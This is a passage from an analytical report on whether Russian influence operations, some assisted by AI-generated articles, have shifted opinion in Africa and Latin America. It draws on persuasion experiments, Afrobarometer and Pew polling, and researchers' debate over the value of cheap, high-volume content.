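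In a separate test, Wack and colleagues found that coverage of guns and crime in the articles rose sharply between June and October, even after they allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operators intended this or it was a side effect of the new method.

To test persuasion, researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after. The 880 participants in the final analysis rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5, a method adapted from the 2024 experiment *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and participants found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came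 from. AI therefore let the operators produce many more articles with no clear loss of persuasiveness, but it did not make the articles more persuasive.

The study has several limits. The operators changed their sources and their method at the same time, and they may have changed other things that outsiders couldn't see, such as the number of staff. The participants had agreed to read an article, so their answers don't show how many people would have found DCWeekly or finished reading it. They were American, like the readers the site was aimed at. The wider network also spread stories through media in West Africa and Egypt, but Wack and colleagues didn't test those stories on anyone there.

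Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make DCWeekly look like a working newspaper. The 2.4-fold increase was mostly in these articles. The site was probably useful because of its invented stories. More than a dozen of them succeeded, including one in which President Zelensky bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of the US Congress.

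Later evidence supports the finding about output. CopyCop, which uses similar methods, set up hundreds of websites in 2025. There is less evidence that AI brings in readers. Rybar's AI-written tweets, for example, did well mainly on accounts that already had many followers.

### Opinion of Russia in Africa

The broadest survey comes from Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews people face to face. *Popular perceptions of Russia lag, even as its influence grows across Africa* (Ghambi, Torsu and Logan, 2026) analyses the network's interviews with 50,961 people in 38 countries between January 2024 and September 2025. On average, 36% thought Russia's economic and political influence on their country was positive and 23% thought it was negative. The other 42% had no opinion or chose neither. Many more people thought the influence of China (62%) and the United States (52%) was positive.

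In the 24 countries with an earlier survey from 2019–2021, positive views rose from 34% to 37%, and negative views rose more, from 17% to 23%. More people had therefore formed an opinion. Because the earlier surveys took place before the full-scale invasion, the comparison can't show how much of the change came after 2022.

These averages hide large differences between countries. The balance of opinion shifted towards Russia in eight of the 24 countries and against it in 12, by 10 points or more in nine of those. In Mali, positive views rose from 56% to 88%. In neighbouring Guinea, where the army also seized power in 2021, they fell from 63% to 49%. The survey also leaves out three countries where Russia has been especially active. Afrobarometer could not carry out its regular survey in Burkina Faso or Niger, and has never worked in the Central African Republic. Before the recent coups, 54%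 of people in Burkina Faso and 43% in Niger saw Russian influence as positive, so current figures there might well be above the African average.

Some Malians may also have hidden their real views from the interviewers. Criticising the military government's main ally could feel risky in a region where Peruchon and Layan found few journalists willing to talk to them, even anonymously. That could inflate the 88%, though it seems unlikely to account for all of it.

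The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has more recent figures for fewer countries. *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States* (Poushter, Gubbala and Miner, 2026) reports on interviews from February to May 2026. Pew did not ask about Russia in these ten countries in 2022, so the table compares the last survey before the invasion with the first one after it.

| Country | Favourable view of Russia, last survey before the invasion | First survey after it | 2026 |
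|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 33% (2017) | 40% (2024) | 42% |
| Kenya | 38% (2019) | 40% (2023) | 37% |
| Nigeria | 41% (2019) | 41% (2023) | 45% |
| South Africa | 32% (2019) | 28% (2023) | 34% |
| Argentina | 36% (2019) | 17% (2023) | 28% |
| Brazil | 34% (2019) | 18% (2023) | 24% |
| Chile | 34% (2017) | 20% (2024) | 24% |
| Colombia | 32% (2017) | 32% (2024) | 34% |
| Mexico | 38% (2019) | 34% (2023) | 40% |
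| Peru | 41% (2017) | 47% (2024) | 41% |

Pew asks for an overall opinion of Russia and Afrobarometer asks about its influence, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In the four African countries Pew surveyed, favourable views of Russia have changed by no more than 6 percentage points since the first survey after the invasion of Ukraine. Confidence in Vladimir Putin's handling of world affairs has risen more in two of them, from 33% to 42% in Ghana between 2024 and 2026 and from 45% to 51% in Nigeria between 2025 and 2026.

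### Opinion of Russia in Latin America

The share of people with a favourable view of Russia roughly halved in Argentina and Brazil between 2019 and 2023, and it has not returned to its earlier level in either country. Views in Mexico and Colombia hardly changed. In all six Latin American countries surveyed, people thought even less of Putin than of Russia, although confidence in him rose by 9 points in Chile and 8 in Colombia from 2024 to 2026.

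Latinobarómetro, a regional polling organisation, also found strong distrust of Putin. *AMLAT Radar 2026* (González, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) analyses its survey of 12,000 people in ten countries at the end of 2025. Respondents named Donald Trump most often as the world leader they trusted least, and Putin second. Anger at Trump may have hidden some of the distrust of Putin. Respondents also rated Russia as less democratic than in the previous survey, from the second half of 2021. Even then, before the full-scale invasion, only 17% viewed Russia positively, according to Diálogo Américas' *China and Russia the worst image among Latin Americans*.

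In Peru, confidence in President Zelensky fell from 29% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. The forged letters could not have caused this fall, because Pew finished its interviews on 13 May, eight days before the letters reached the schools. Without those dates, the poll could easily be mistaken for evidence that Dark Clark's attempt to damage Ukraine's reputation in Peru had worked.

### Other reasons for a change in opinion

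Even where views of Russia have improved, propaganda is only one possible cause. In Mali, Wagner and then Africa Corps arrived as French troops left, and Russia became the military government's main security partner. People who blamed France for failing to stop the insurgents had a reason to welcome a replacement even if they had never read Russian propaganda. Most Malians also welcome China's influence, according to Afrobarometer's *Malians Welcome Influence of Russia, China, and AES*.

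Anger at France came before the campaigns that exploit it. ECFR's *The bear and the bot farm* calls Moscow's propaganda machine powerful, but says it taps into existing antipathy. Aldu Cornelissen, who contributed to the NATO centre's study of five countries, similarly told the German broadcaster DW that in Africa the West is historically the villain. Terren, Van Aelst and Van Damme (2025) compare Russian engagement, Russian campaigns and public opinion in Mali and Burkina Faso. If all three rise together, the campaigns may have changed opinion, or Moscow may have put more effort into places where opinion was already turning in its favour.

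The effect of food prices is harder to separate from that of propaganda. The war made grain more expensive, and many people whom Morley-Davies and colleagues studied blamed the West and its sanctions. Russian media may have influenced whom they blamed.

Namibia, South Africa, Angola and Mozambique all rate Russia above the African average, while Botswana and Zambia are near the bottom. Ghambi and colleagues think this probably reflects the Soviet Union's role in the independence struggles, as well as more recent relations. Russia is also increasing its ordinary diplomacy. Semafor's *Russia expands its soft power influence across Africa* (2026) reports that Russia has moved about 100 staff from Europe to missions in Africa, has tripled scholarship places for African students, and plans to open about a dozen new embassies.

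Russia may not need Africans to like it. Morley-Davies and colleagues thought that, outside Mali, the operations were more likely to encourage neutrality or apathy about Ukraine than active support for Russia. Afrobarometer found that 72% of Africans who had heard of the war wanted their country to stay neutral. Neutrality suits Russia, but one would expect it anyway in countries with a long tradition of non-alignment. Community of Democracies' *Russia's Strategic Resurgence in Africa* (2026) argues that Russia has succeeded despite public opinion, by winning over elites. If so, a national survey could miss the few people whose opinions matter most to Russia.

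### Studies of exposure to Russian media

To isolate the effect of Russian propaganda, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) uses the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik to do this, comparing Twitter users in the EU with users elsewhere, before and after the ban. Among users who had previously interacted with the two outlets, the average slant of posts became less pro-Russian in the EU than elsewhere. The share of pro-Russian tweets also fell, by about 14%, but this could have been due to chance.

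The result suggests that Russian state media affected what some of their followers posted, but those followers may have kept the same opinions and had fewer RT articles to share. They were also Europeans, in countries where Russia was very unpopular.

Afrobarometer has no data on who saw Russian material, but it asked how often people got news from each medium. Among those who frequently got news from social media, 38% saw Russia's influence as positive and 26% as negative. Among those who never did, the figures were 32% and 21%. Following the news seems to help people form an opinion without pushing them consistently toward or against Russia. If Russian propaganda dominated African social media and persuaded most of its readers, the difference between the two groups should have been much larger for positive views than for negative ones.

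In the same survey, only 12% of respondents regularly read newspapers for news, while 59% listened to the radio, which suggests that written articles have limited reach. Most of the known AI-assisted material in Africa was text or online video, so an operator who wants a mass audience still needs broadcasters.

Samantha Bradshaw, a specialist in technology and security, has studied exposure more directly in Mali and Côte d'Ivoire. The Shorenstein Center's *Disinformation without deception* summarises her conclusion that Russian narratives can influence people who recognise them as misleading, because the narratives fit their existing grievances. Surveys that measure only belief in false claims could miss this effect.

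A larger experiment is planned in Kenya, where about 5,000 city dwellers aged 18 to 40 will read social media posts and answer questions about them. Arbuzova, Olofsgård and Perrotta Berlin published the plan in August 2026, in *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, before reporting any results. The experiment should give better evidence on how susceptible young Kenyans are, though it won't show how often they see such posts in ordinary life.

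### The dispute over cheap, AI-made content

Antonio Giustozzi makes the sceptical case in RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?* (2025). He accepts that Wagner's operations in Africa weakened France and helped Russia, but credits this largely to Wagner's ability to work with local media and influencers. He writes that the Russians know social media campaigns have limited impact without such partners. He doubts that AI will give Russia a decisive advantage in Europe, where major media won't cooperate.

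The cases from Africa and Latin America mostly support Giustozzi. Politology spent its money on placements and political work, and Dark Clark's largest success depended on journalists. Stop News, which used AI scripts and an AI newsreader, attracted few followers. Giustozzi's argument about the poor quality of Russia's own AI models is weaker, because the operators in the documented cases used American ones.

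Other researchers argue that content can be worth making even if almost all of it fails, because it costs very little and the people behind it can deny involvement. Sophie Williams-Dunning, also of RUSI, told BBC News (*The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, 2026) that this deniability makes AI video campaigns harder to counter than RT and Sputnik, which Western governments could sanction. The best example is DCWeekly, whose operators quickly built several similar sites after the BBC exposed it in December 2023. A single story about yachts had already reached Congress.

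Posting in high volume could also make propaganda more persuasive, because people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited it by posting the same message in many places. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines whether AI could make this tactic more effective by rewording the message each time.

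A sceptic could reply that repetition only persuades people who keep seeing the message, and hardly anyone visits the Pravda sites. The yacht story also needed real Americans with large followings to spread it. Both sides can accept this evidence, because AI makes more attempts possible and an attempt usually succeeds when someone with an audience repeats it. AI should therefore be most useful to operators who already have friendly newspapers, broadcasters and influencers. Politology fits that description better than any other known covert network in Africa, but the published evidence of its AI use concerns press summaries and translation.

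### Exaggeration by operators and by their critics

Politology's staff and Dark Clark's operators both exaggerated their success in internal reports. Citing output and views helps them exaggerate because operators can buy both, and a manager in Moscow can't easily check whether anyone in Windhoek changed their mind.

Public warnings can add to the problem. Giustozzi argues that Western media exaggerate how effective Russian operations are, which strengthens Russia's reputation but does little to help it achieve specific objectives. That reputation may still help the contractors make money.

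Playing down the operations also has risks. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that scepticism can become "an inadvertent assist to Moscow's denials". It notes that African governments, fact-checkers and civil society groups have raised the most urgent concerns. Those concerns are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how many people the propaganda has persuaded.

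A warning can also be useful without making any claim about Russia's power, like the one that UGEL 06 sent to schools in Lima.
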